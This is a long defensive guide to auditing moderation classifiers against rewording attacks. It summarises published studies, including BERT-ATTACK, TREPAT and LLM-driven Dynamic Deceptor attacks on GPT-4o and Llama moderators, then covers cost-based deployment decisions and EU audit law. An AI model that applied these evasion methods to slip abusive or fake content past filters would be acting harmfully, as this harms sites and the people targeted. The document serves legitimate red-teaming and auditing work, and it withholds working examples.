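Li and colleagues reported their findings to the companies whose services they attacked, and the companies replied that they would fix the problems in the next version. An outside auditor should do the same before publishing. The private report should include the altered texts, the dates, the scores and any version number, so the company can reproduce the errors. The auditor and the company should also agree on a publication date, or the company could delay publication indefinitely.

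A weakness in a vendor's classifier affects every site that uses it. The auditor may not know which sites those are, so the vendor should warn its clients. Some of them could send more texts to moderators until a fix is ready. The public report can give the success rates, the test conditions and the general kind of weakness. It should leave out working examples and lists of effective words, which would help people evade the classifier on sites that haven't yet responded.

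The auditor should keep some of the successful examples out of the private report. If the next version classifies the disclosed texts correctly but still fails on the withheld ones, the company has probably corrected individual examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

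## What tests of review and news classifiers have found

An auditor who knows how similar classifiers have failed can decide where to look first. For news, the most systematic evidence comes from the BODEGA experiments. Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four classifiers in each of four tasks, with untargeted and targeted versions of every attack, for a total of 256 experiments.

The hyperpartisan task uses whole news articles, and the propaganda task uses single sentences. In fact checking, the classifier takes a claim and passages from Wikipedia and predicts whether the passages support or refute the claim. In rumour detection, it takes a Twitter thread and predicts whether the opening post spread a rumour. The classifiers are a BiLSTM trained from scratch, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma language model.

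Six of the attacks replace words, DeepWordBug misspells them, and SCPN paraphrases the whole text. For four of the attacks, which were untargeted, the table gives the share of decisions changed and the number of queries per text, averaged over the four classifiers. The text lengths come from *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, which uses the same data.

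| Task | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | TextFooler | Genetic attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 90% / 910 | 77% / 793 | 81% / 1,741 | 33% / 391 |
| Propaganda | 24 | 72% / 76 | 72% / 62 | 84% / 887 | 26% / 27 |
| Fact checking | 41 | 83% / 153 | 70% / 110 | 77% / 846 | 31% / 54 |
| Rumours | 320 | 62% / 860 | 46% / 654 | 53% / 2,605 | 19% / 236 |

BERT-ATTACK had the best BODEGA score in every task except propaganda, where the genetic attack did slightly better but used over ten times as many queries. SCPN changed 82% of the decisions on hyperpartisan news with only 12 queries per text, but these changes mean little because its output had almost nothing in common with the original articles, with a semantic similarity score of 0.09 out of 1.

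Some of the changed decisions in the table were probably corrections, because the classifiers were often wrong about the original texts. On propaganda, their F-scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. An F-score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

### Text length and repetition

BERT-ATTACK changed 90% of classifier decisions on hyperpartisan articles but only 62% on rumour threads, although both are long. A long article offers many words to replace, and it usually repeats its message, so changing one sentence doesn't change the overall meaning. In one example, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in an article celebrating the Syrian army's victory, which made one fact wrong but kept the article's slant.

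Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread gives the classifier some evidence about credibility, so the attack has to alter many posts when a thread is long. Replies also rarely repeat what the opening post says, so one bad substitution in that post can change what the whole thread is about. The language model that proposes replacements was trained on well-formed text, but tweets are often not well formed.

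BERT-ATTACK's targeted results, averaged over the four classifiers, cast doubt on part of this explanation. These attacks used only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly identified.

| Task | Decisions changed, untargeted | Caught texts let through, targeted | Queries, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 85% | 1,098 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 84% | 89 |
| Fact checking | 83% | 76% | 190 |
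| Rumours | 62% | 89% | 240 |

Rumour detection goes from the hardest task to attack to the easiest when the attack is targeted. The likelier cause is that the classifiers lean towards "not a rumour", the correct label for about two thirds of the threads in the dataset, rather than that the structure of the threads protects them, since that should have hindered the targeted attack too. This lean would make it easy to get a rumour classified as an ordinary thread and hard to get an ordinary thread classified as a rumour. A site that wants to stop rumours should therefore pay more attention to the 89% than to the 62%.

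The 89% figure also has weaknesses. All the test threads are about one event, the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and probably fewer than 150 of them are rumours. The altered threads scored only about 0.45 for semantic similarity to the originals, although BODEGA's similarity measure may work badly on tweets.

### How many altered texts kept their meaning

Przybyła and colleagues checked 80 high-scoring altered texts by hand and judged that 66 of them (82.5%) had kept enough of their meaning for the attack to count as a success. All 80 came from attacks on the BiLSTM, the weakest classifier. The share would surely have been lower in a random sample, so an auditor can't multiply an attack success rate by 82.5% to find how often attacks succeed and keep enough of the text's meaning.

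The standard was also lenient. It allowed typing errors, bad grammar, small changes in meaning, and larger changes confined to unimportant sentences, such as the one about Aleppo. Only 23 of the 80 texts (29%) meant exactly the same as the original. One of these replaced "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage.

The share of altered texts that kept exactly the same meaning was highest for propaganda, at 10 of 20, and lowest for fact checking, at 2 of 20. A fact-checking claim often depends on a single name or number. For example, BERT-ATTACK changed the year in "Hannah and Her Sisters is an American 1986 film" to 1987. This made a true claim false, so the classifier was right to change its decision.

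### Whether larger models are safer

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and larger language models are often more vulnerable than BERT, with attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful. That figure comes from targeted attacks on fact checking, where the best BODEGA score was 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. On hyperpartisan news, BERT was more vulnerable, with a best score of 0.57 compared with 0.31 for Gemma 7B.

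The pattern is more complicated for individual attacks. The table gives the share of caught texts that each attack got past BERT and past Gemma 7B.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: BERT / Gemma 7B | TextFooler: BERT / Gemma 7B | DeepWordBug: BERT / Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 95% / 55% | 85% / 40% | 20% / 5% |
| Propaganda | 79% / 78% | 77% / 65% | 64% / 29% |
| Fact checking | 62% / 80% | 49% / 40% | 27% / 3% |
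| Rumours | 69% / 100% | 70% / 90% | 56% / 31% |

Gemma 7B resisted misspellings much better than BERT in every task, but it had no such consistent advantage against word replacement. In fact checking, it was more vulnerable than BERT to some attacks, but TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack all succeeded less often against it.

BERT-ATTACK got 95% of the hyperpartisan articles past Gemma 2B, as many as past BERT, which makes any rule about model size even harder to defend. Przybyła and colleagues also trained Gemma with a method that needs less computation because it adjusts a small set of added weights at reduced numerical precision, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of size. They do show that a site can't assume that replacing BERT with a larger model will protect it, even if the larger model is more accurate on unaltered text.

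### Language-model rewrites under a query limit

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* allowed only 50 queries per text and introduced an attack called TREPAT. A language model with 7 billion parameters rewrites each fragment of a text several times, usually making it more formal or less formal. TREPAT then splits the rewrites into small changes and combines these using beam search guided by the classifier's score. A simpler version submits the rewrites whole.

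The table gives the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed, with BODEGA's unlimited result for comparison.

| Task | BERT-ATTACK, no limit | BERT-ATTACK, 50 queries | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96% | 0% | 19% | 30% |
| Propaganda | 70% | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact checking | 77% | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 44% | 5% | 14% | 17% |

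The 50-query limit stopped BERT-ATTACK completely on news articles. The attack begins by testing how much each word matters, so on a 709-word article it runs out of queries before it replaces anything. A long article gives an attacker more words to replace when queries are unlimited, but under this limit it is much safer than a sentence.

TREPAT's success on articles shows this protection is partial. But its rewrites go beyond synonyms. It turned "they know nothing at all about catholicism" into "they don't have a clue about catholicism", which no word-for-word attack could do. It also needs the classifier's scores, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could achieve in 50 attempts.

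Two linguists compared TREPAT's output with that of the strongest competing attack on 350 texts, without knowing which was which. When they thought one version preserved the meaning better, they chose TREPAT's in 64% of cases for propaganda and 75% for hyperpartisan news. This shows that TREPAT usually preserves meaning better than its competitor, but not that its texts are valid. The version of TREPAT that uses whole rewrites needs particular caution, because its semantic similarity score for propaganda was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the version that makes small changes.

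Larger classifiers again had no clear advantage. Whole rewrites changed 75% of Gemma 7B's decisions on propaganda and 56% of BERT's, but on hyperpartisan news they changed 23% of Gemma 7B's and 30% of BERT's. The size of the rewriting model also mattered little. In preliminary tests of six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, none was best in every task.

### Language models as moderators

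A site can also moderate with a language model that hasn't been trained on the task, by describing the rule in a prompt and asking for a label. This is called zero-shot classification. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B in this role, with access only to the labels the models returned.

The main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses several language models. One explains why the moderator flagged the text, another turns this into instructions, and a third follows them to rewrite the text. A fourth checks that the new version is similar enough to the original. If the attack fails, the process repeats with the moderator's latest output, for up to eight rounds. The table compares Dynamic Deceptor with PromptAttack, an older method that uses fixed instructions, such as to replace words with synonyms, add typos or paraphrase.

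| Texts | Dynamic Deceptor on GPT-4o | Dynamic Deceptor on Llama 3 70B | PromptAttack on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 52% | 64% | 1% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 97% | 99% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 75% | 86% | 0% |
| Fake news statements | 65% | 100% | 1% |

PromptAttack's results suggest that blind rewording rarely fools these models. The comparison didn't include a synonym attack that searches for the most damaging words, so it doesn't show whether the models would resist one.

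Many of Dynamic Deceptor's apparent successes may not be valid examples. Sultana and colleagues had a language model judge how similar each rewrite was to the original, but when they inspected the output themselves, rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive. Spam messages often lost their links and phone numbers, and some fake news statements gained invented scenarios.

The same problem affects their test of whether the rewrites fool other models. Every rewritten hateful post that had fooled GPT-4o also fooled a separate hate-speech classifier. Sultana and colleagues see this as evidence that the attack transfers well, but one would also expect this result if the posts were no longer hateful. Without human labels, there is no way to tell these explanations apart.

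GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, and there appears to be no comparable published synonym-attack test of late-2026 frontier models used as moderators. A site that uses one of these newer models has to run its own test.

### Changing the tone of fake news

Fake-news detectors can depend on tone as well as on particular words. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, had a language model rewrite articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. This is a broader change than synonym substitution, but it is useful for testing because an article's label should still be correct as long as the facts are unchanged.

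In the main test, real articles were made negative in tone and fake ones positive. The table gives each detector's macro F1, the average of its F-scores for real and fake news, on a scale from 0 to 100. PolitiFact contains mostly political stories, and GossipCop celebrity news.

| Detector | PolitiFact, before / after | GossipCop, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 81.3 / 59.8 | 74.1 / 58.0 |
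| SheepDog, trained to ignore writing style | 89.9 / 78.4 | 77.1 / 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 72.7 / 67.7 | 54.4 / 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 58.4 / 53.3 | 46.8 / 41.4 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues describe the trained detectors as less robust because their scores fell further. But SheepDog still scored higher after the attack than either zero-shot model did before it. A site choosing between these detectors should consider their scores after the attack as well as how far they fell.

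Neutral rewriting hid fake news from Llama better than positive or negative rewriting did. Llama had correctly identified 267 fake GossipCop articles, but it classified 128 of them as real after neutral rewriting, compared with 26 after positive rewriting and 34 after negative rewriting. Llama apparently associates a neutral tone with honest reporting, so writing fake news in that tone could help it escape detection.

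The same pattern appeared on PolitiFact, but with much less data. That test set has 90 articles. Llama correctly identified only 22 of the fake ones, and it missed 10 of those 22 after neutral rewriting. An expert checked the facts in 30 rewritten PolitiFact articles. All ten neutral versions were accurate, but some negative ones changed the content of quotations.

### Reviews in English and Ukrainian

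Most of the evidence on English-language reviews concerns sentiment classifiers. Attack success rates depend heavily on the constraints placed on substitutions, as Morris and colleagues showed with a stricter version of TextFooler.

Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, extended the evidence to Ukrainian. They trained three language models on reviews rated one to five stars, on news headlines from five topics, and on Telegram posts that annotators had marked as manipulative or not. Ukrainian words change form according to their role in the sentence, so each replacement needs the right ending. No Ukrainian embedding kept antonyms apart, so their version of TextFooler takes synonyms from a dictionary instead.

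The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points. The ranges cover the three trained models, and the last column gives the results when GPT-4o classified texts that had already fooled one of them.

| Texts | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | GPT-4o, on texts from TextFooler / BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 25 | 28–40 | 11–13 | 15.0 / 7.8 |
| Headlines | 11 | 11–15 | 20–27 | 0.8 / 10.8 |
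| Telegram posts | 83 | 33–37 | 19–25 | 6.9 / 7.8 |

The paper gives two different accuracies for the same model on unaltered headlines, 88.6% and 98.8%. If the higher one is right, the largest drop in accuracy that TextFooler caused on headlines was about 26 points, not 15.

Mudryi and Ignatenko tried replacing one word at a time with a synonym and kept the most damaging replacement for each text. This single change lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points on reviews and by 3 to 7 points on the other texts.

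According to the paper's summary, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by between 6.9 and 15.0 points. That range leaves out a fall of only 0.8 points on headlines altered by TextFooler. The 15-point fall was on reviews for which GPT-4o gave the correct star rating only 44% of the time before alteration and 29% after. There are five possible ratings, so a change from five stars to four counts as an error, even though a slightly weaker adjective could justify the change.

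GPT-4o's results may understate or overstate its weakness. The texts were made to fool other models, and a direct attack would probably have done more damage. But many of the substitutions were bad. Mudryi and Ignatenko checked 900 examples by hand, and the share with an acceptable replacement ranged from 23% to 51%, depending on the attack and the type of text. BERT-ATTACK changed one review so that it praised the fresh, aromatic milk instead of the cookies.

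The study is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to English, but it can't show whether Ukrainian classifiers are more or less vulnerable than English ones, because the attacks used different sources of synonyms. The multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa lost less accuracy on average than the model trained specifically on Ukrainian. Under TextFooler, XLM-RoBERTa lost 24 points and the Ukrainian model lost 30. A model built for a site's own language therefore won't necessarily be more robust.

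### Attacks on fake-review detectors

These sentiment results don't measure how easily a fake review gets past a detector. Published synonym attacks on fake-review detectors appear to be rare. Chen and colleagues' test on Amazon reviews is probably the closest, although its labels don't reliably identify fakes.

Tests of fake-review detectors may give different results from tests of sentiment classifiers. Swapping in a synonym can turn mild praise into a complaint, but a fake review stays fake because the label depends on who wrote it. More altered reviews might therefore count as valid than in sentiment tests, provided they still say what the hotel owner wants. But a detector that also uses account activity, as Yelp's does, may catch the review whatever its wording. It isn't clear which effect would be larger, so a site worried about fake reviews needs to test its own detector on known fakes.

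### Which findings recur

The studies covered several tasks, two languages and very different models, and all found that rewording can change a substantial share of decisions. The size of the effect is much less certain, because none of the studies had people judge enough altered texts to give a valid success rate for its main results, and the highest rates tend to come from the loosest constraints.

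Both BODEGA's original experiments and the tests of TREPAT found that larger models aren't reliably safer. The two sets of tests share datasets and the same four types of classifier, so they aren't fully independent. The evidence that Gemma resists misspellings comes from BODEGA alone, although PromptAttack's failure against GPT-4o and Llama 3 is consistent with it.

The evidence that a query limit protects long texts is broader. BERT-ATTACK collapsed on articles, and Guo and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded far more often on Yelp reviews when it was allowed more queries. By contrast, the finding that a neutral tone is an advantage comes from a detailed analysis of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the finding that rumours are easy to hide comes from threads about one event.

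The results for BERT and RoBERTa remain directly relevant to sites that use them, and some may well still do so because these models are cheap and fast enough to run on every comment. Few sites would now choose GPT-4o or the first Gemma models for a new filter, so the percentages for those models are mainly of historical interest, though an auditor can rerun the same attacks on their successors.

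## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or retrain

A valid success rate of 16% may be harmless on a site where staff read every review but serious on one where nobody does. To decide how to respond, the site's operators have to convert the rate into an expected number of errors and judge how much those errors matter. They need to estimate how many texts arrive, how many of them are forbidden, how many abusers reword their texts, how serious each kind of error is, and how many errors someone catches later.

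### From a success rate to a number of reviews

Suppose the site in the invented audit receives 1,000,000 reviews a month, of which 20,000 are forbidden, and is choosing between two models. Model A is the filter from that audit, which catches 90% of forbidden reviews and has a valid success rate of 16%. Model B catches 87% but has a valid success rate of 6%.

Model A catches 18,000 forbidden reviews a month and misses 2,000 when no one rewords them. If every author of a caught review attacked the filter as effectively as the audit did, 16% of the caught reviews, or 2,880, would also get through. If only a share $s$ of these authors do so, A misses 2,000 + 2,880$s$ reviews a month. By the same calculation, B misses 2,600 + 1,044$s$.

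| Share of abusers who adapt | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| 10% | 2,288 | 2,704 |
| 33% | 2,950 | 2,945 |
| 50% | 3,440 | 3,122 |
| 100% | 4,880 | 3,644 |

A is better if fewer than about 33% of abusers adapt, and B is better if more do. In general, if a model catches a share $c$ of forbidden reviews and has a valid success rate of $v$, the break-even point is

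$$s^* = \frac{c_A - c_B}{c_A v_A - c_B v_B} = \frac{0.90 - 0.87}{0.144 - 0.0522} \approx 0.33.$$

The number of forbidden reviews cancels out, so it doesn't affect which model misses fewer, only how much the choice matters. If the site received 1,000 a month instead of 20,000, the models would differ by only about 62 missed reviews a month even if every abuser adapted, and the site could reasonably choose on price or speed.

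The break-even point is sensitive to the other inputs.

| Change to the example | B misses fewer if $s$ is above |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A's valid success rate is 12%, the lower end of its 95% interval | 54% |
| A's valid success rate is 20%, the upper end | 23% |
| B catches 89% of forbidden reviews | 11% |
| B catches 80% of forbidden reviews | Never |

A low catch rate does a lot of harm because it applies to every forbidden review, while robustness helps only with reviews whose writers try to evade the filter. If B caught only 80% of forbidden reviews, A would miss fewer than B even if every abuser attacked the filter.

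### Adding wrongly removed reviews

Acceptable reviews outnumber forbidden ones by 49 to 1 on this site, so a small difference in how often the models wrongly remove acceptable reviews can determine which model is better. Suppose A wrongly removes 0.4% of acceptable reviews (3,920 a month) and B removes 0.5% (4,900). If the site's operators consider a missed forbidden review twice as harmful as a wrong removal, B's 980 extra removals do as much harm as 490 misses, and B is better only if more than 59% of abusers adapt. If B instead removed 0.3% of acceptable reviews, it would be better whenever more than 6% adapted.

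An audit of 300 acceptable reviews couldn't detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. The site needs a much larger sample to measure a difference that small, but each review takes little work to test because it doesn't have to be attacked.

The site should have staff label a random sample of removed reviews, because the number of successful appeals is a poor substitute. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many, because many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal.

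### How many abusers adapt

The audit measures how well a capable attack works, not how many people would try one. Wang and colleagues' annotators thought 8% of toxic messages had been altered to get past a filter. If 8% of abusers adapted on this site, A would miss about 2,230 reviews and B about 2,684, so A would be the better choice. But the 8% includes respellings, and few of the writers can have searched as thoroughly as an attack program does. The figure also comes from other platforms, whose filters may have given people more or less reason to adapt.

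The site can get a better estimate from its own records by counting how often a similar review arrives soon after a rejection. This count misses people who change accounts or choose careful wording from the start. It also includes people who took out the insult and resubmitted an acceptable complaint, as the site wants, so staff should read a sample of the rejected reviews alongside the similar ones that followed.

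The answer also depends on who the abusers are. Suppose paid sellers of fake reviews write 4,000 of the 20,000 forbidden reviews and all of them adapt, while only 5% of the other authors do. The overall share of adapted reviews is then 24%, close enough to the break-even point that sampling error in A's success rate could reverse the choice. That share could also rise after release, because sellers have a reason to learn what works and reuse it.

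If every abuser adapted and A's valid success rate were 20%, A would miss 5,600 reviews a month. If the site can tolerate that many, it can release A without estimating $s$. Otherwise, it should work out a plausible range for $s$. If the break-even point falls inside that range, the site can't tell from the audit alone which model is better, and it should either collect more evidence or add a measure that reduces the effect of adaptation.

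### What catches a review later

Readers report reviews, staff check posts, and other software monitors account activity. If these checks catch the same share of each model's missed reviews, they reduce the harm without changing the break-even point.

The checks may catch a larger share of reworded reviews than of ordinary misses, because reworded reviews come from accounts with a recent rejection and staff can look at new posts from those accounts. Suppose later checks catch 60% of the reworded reviews that get through and 30% of the ordinary misses. A then leaves 1,400 + 1,152$s$ forbidden reviews on the site and B leaves 1,820 + 418$s$, which raises the break-even point to 57%.

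Reports from readers help more with abuse than with fake reviews. The target of a reworded insult will probably report it, but the site shouldn't count on readers to catch many convincing fakes.

### The options

A site can combine several of these measures.

| Option | Findings that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy unchanged | The site could tolerate the errors even if every abuser adapted | A better attack may exist |
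| Deploy with human review near the threshold | Most valid examples score just below the threshold | Staff time, and attackers can aim for a lower score |
| Limit repeated submissions | The attack finds few valid examples in 5 queries but many in 500 | Attackers can use several accounts or practise on another model |
| Hide scores | Label-only attacks find far fewer valid examples than grey-box ones | Attackers can get scores from a substitute model |
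| Use the classifier only to rank texts for moderators | Rewording often flips decisions, but staff can read much of the queue | Reworded texts move down the queue, where staff may not read them |
| Retrain | The failures share a cause the site can fix, such as a few words with a very high κ | The site has to repeat the audit |
| Replace | Another model does better across the plausible range of $s$, or retraining has failed | The new model may have different weaknesses |

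Human review near the threshold is the easiest measure to evaluate with the audit's own data. Suppose the site rejects reviews that score 0.80 or more, and considers having staff read those between 0.60 and 0.80. To estimate how many reworded reviews staff would catch, the auditor has to run the attack again with 0.60 as the target. The first attack stopped as soon as a score fell below 0.80, so many of its valid examples would be in this band, but an attacker who learned about the band would keep rewording until the score fell below 0.60.

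Suppose the band contains 800 of the 2,000 forbidden reviews that A normally misses, and the second attack finds valid examples for 7% of the reviews that A or the staff would otherwise stop. If staff recognise every forbidden review they read, A now misses 1,200 + 1,316$s$ forbidden reviews. B misses more than this at every value of $s$, so the site no longer needs to know how many abusers adapt. B might also improve with a band of its own, so a fair comparison would give it one.

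Staff have to read the reviews in the band, about 20,400 a month if it contains 2% of the acceptable reviews. At 60 reviews an hour, this takes 340 hours, the work of about two full-time moderators. If 10% of abusers adapt, the band keeps about 956 more forbidden reviews off the site each month. At $20 an hour, moderation costs about $7 for each forbidden review kept off, which the site can compare with the harm a published one does.

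Limiting submissions takes much less work than retraining. The auditor can use the attack results at each query budget to estimate how much a limit would help, but should separately test the limit against texts prepared on a substitute model, since an attacker needs to submit those only once. Hiding the classifier's scores helps only if the site currently shows them, and few sites do.

### Blocking a release because of the raw rate

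Refusing to release model A solely because the attack flipped 40% of its decisions would probably be a mistake. Most of the flips weren't valid examples, and A would stop about three quarters of the forbidden reviews even if every abuser adapted.

The site also has to consider what it would do without the model. If it posted everything, all 20,000 forbidden reviews would appear. If staff read all 1,000,000 reviews at 60 an hour, the site would need about a hundred full-time moderators. A filter that people can sometimes fool may still be much better than either alternative, especially if the site uses it as a preliminary step before human judgement, as Przybyła and colleagues note some platforms do.

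A high raw rate can justify blocking a release. For example, if the site plans to dismiss its moderators because of the new filter, it should wait until people have judged the flipped reviews, since a delay of a few weeks costs less than rehiring staff.

### Dismissing the rate

It is a mistake to ignore the audit result because nobody seems to be attacking the filter. Synonym attacks are hard to spot, so the absence of known attacks is weak evidence that none occur.

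Small rates can also matter at high volume. Veeramachaneni, senior author on the single-word study, told Chandler that a difference of as little as 2% can be important because classifiers handle billions of interactions. The largest platforms do handle that many, but the effect also depends on how many abusers adapt. On the invented site, cutting A's valid success rate by two percentage points would stop 360 more forbidden reviews a month if every abuser adapted, but only 36 if a tenth did.

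The valid success rate can also understate the problem. An altered review may fail the test for meaning and still break the rules, like the one that called a waitress an idiot and the soup unfriendly. Suppose judges in the invented audit found 24 such reviews among the 120 they read, in addition to the 48 valid examples. The attack could then turn 24% of caught reviews, rather than 16%, into forbidden reviews that the filter would post. For abuse, the site should use 24% in the cost calculation. For fake reviews, which have to convince readers, 16% is probably closer.

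Counting missed reviews also gives each one equal weight. Ten fake accusations of food poisoning against one restaurant could close it, but they count the same as ten insults spread over ten restaurants, which may do little damage. A site that fears a campaign of fake accusations should estimate the harm from one separately.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires online services operating in the European Union to report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must include indicators of accuracy, the possible rate of error, and any safeguards. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large online platform, so Larkspoon might not have to report.

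Article 15 doesn't define accuracy or require tests on altered texts. If no abusers adapt, model A makes 5,920 errors in 1,000,000 decisions, counting both misses and wrong removals, so the site could report 99.4% accuracy. If every abuser adapted, its accuracy would still be 99.1%, although it would catch 75.6% of forbidden reviews instead of 90%. A filter that posted everything would be 98% accurate.

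Davy calls the figures platforms have published under this provision "essentially meaningless". He recommends reporting precision, the share of removed content that broke the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking content the platform caught. Recall would show the effect of an attack much better than accuracy, but only if the platform also measured it on altered texts.

Article 17 is one of two other articles that limit the deployment options. It requires hosting services, including small ones, to give users a clear reason when they remove or demote content for breaking the law or the site's terms, and to disclose any automated means used to make the decision. The site doesn't have to reveal a score, but a rejected abuser usually learns the decision, which is enough for a label-only attack. The duty also covers ranking that makes a review less visible to readers, but apparently not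 ranking that only orders the moderators' queue. An exception for high-volume deceptive commercial content could cover some fake-review campaigns.

Under Article 20, online platforms must let users complain about such decisions, and can't settle the complaints with automation alone. A filter that wrongly removes many reviews therefore creates work for staff. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from this article unless they run a very large platform.

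Under Article 34, very large platforms must also assess systemic risks, such as negative effects on fundamental rights or civic discourse. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), an extract from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). The assessment must consider moderation systems and "intentional manipulation" of the service, which could reasonably include rewording posts to get past a filter.

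Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, and it lists testing and adapting algorithms as one option. Together, these articles give a large platform a good reason to run a synonym-attack audit, but they don't explicitly require one.

Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

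The detailed rules are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Its recitals, which explain the binding articles, say that audits of algorithmic systems, including moderation systems, should include tests such as adversarial testing and independent checks of accuracy figures. The binding articles require less. Under Article 10, auditors must test a platform's internal controls, but they have to test its compliance with an obligation directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. An auditor could therefore comply with the regulation without testing how a classifier handles reworded posts.

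The regulation also classes third-party tests of moderation systems for a platform's internal purposes as a non-audit service. A firm can't carry out an Article 37 audit of a platform if, in the previous 12 months, it provided that platform with such a service related to the audited matters. A platform that wants a private synonym-attack audit should therefore hire a firm other than its Article 37 auditor.

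Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples, and requires providers to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

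An ordinary review or comment filter appears to fall outside these rules. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I covers products subject to EU safety laws. Neither annex lists moderating users' posts. The same classifier could become high-risk if, for example, an employer used it to evaluate workers' messages, so a vendor should check how its clients use the model.

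### What published platform audits have tested

Zornetta (2026) describes the Article 37 audits as a response to outsiders' longstanding inability to verify what platforms disclosed. The published audits appear to have done little to solve this problem for resistance to rewording. No published Article 37 audit report seems to describe the auditor running a synonym attack on a moderation classifier, although nobody appears to have searched all the reports.

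In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024, and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard whose techniques include reading documents, interviewing staff, and watching and repeating procedures. These techniques come from financial auditing and mainly establish whether a control exists and works as documented at the time of the audit. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and observing how the algorithm responds, which is much closer to an attack.

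The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) covers recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, so it's only indirect evidence about moderation. It reports that accounting firms did most of the first-round audits of social media platforms. EY audited five of the eight platforms, and KPMG and Deloitte audited one each.

Gjorgjiev (2026) notes that the second round of reports, except for those on Temu and XNXX, appeared in late November and early December 2025. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which is part of that round, covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it couldn't reach a conclusion on ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating. These included the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to which a test of the moderation system's robustness would be most relevant.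 BDO says the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. Neither the negative opinion nor a positive one would therefore show whether X's classifiers are weak or strong.

The audit system may also discourage difficult tests. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who runs a demanding test that the law doesn't clearly require may lose a client. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's previous auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, and that X then replaced it with BDO, though this doesn't prove that X made the change because of the criticism.

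Davy also finds that the platforms' risk reports and audits rarely include measures such as precision and recall. A third round will probably appear in late 2026. A report isn't evidence that the platform's filter can withstand rewording unless it describes an attack, the number of texts and the success rate.

### What the audit report should contain

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act sets minimum contents for audit reports that are a good starting point for a private audit. They include the period covered, the auditor's interests, the methods, the findings, and, if the opinion isn't positive, recommendations with a timetable. The delegated regulation adds the documentation and results of all tests. A synonym-attack audit needs more detail than these rules require.

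| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The option the auditor recommends, its conditions, and who has to act by when |
| System | The model version, threshold, test dates, and what happens to a text after the classifier scores it |
| Scope | The scope statement agreed before testing, with any departures from it |
| Texts | Where they came from, how the auditor sampled them, and how staff confirmed their labels |
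| Attack | The programs, word sources, constraints, access, query budgets, seeds and configuration files, with evidence that the attack works on a model known to be weak |
| Human judgement | The judges' instructions, their agreement, and their labels for unaltered texts |
| Results | Clean accuracy, raw and valid success rates with intervals, the share of altered texts that still break the rules, and the share of acceptable texts wrongly removed |
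| Decision | The expected number of each error, the assumed costs, and the values of $s$ at which the recommendation would change |
| Limits | Attacks, languages and kinds of text that the audit left out, and changes that would require a new test |
| Interests | Who paid for the audit, and any other work the auditor does for the site or its vendor |
| Confidential annex | Altered texts and lists of effective words, for the people who will repair the classifier |

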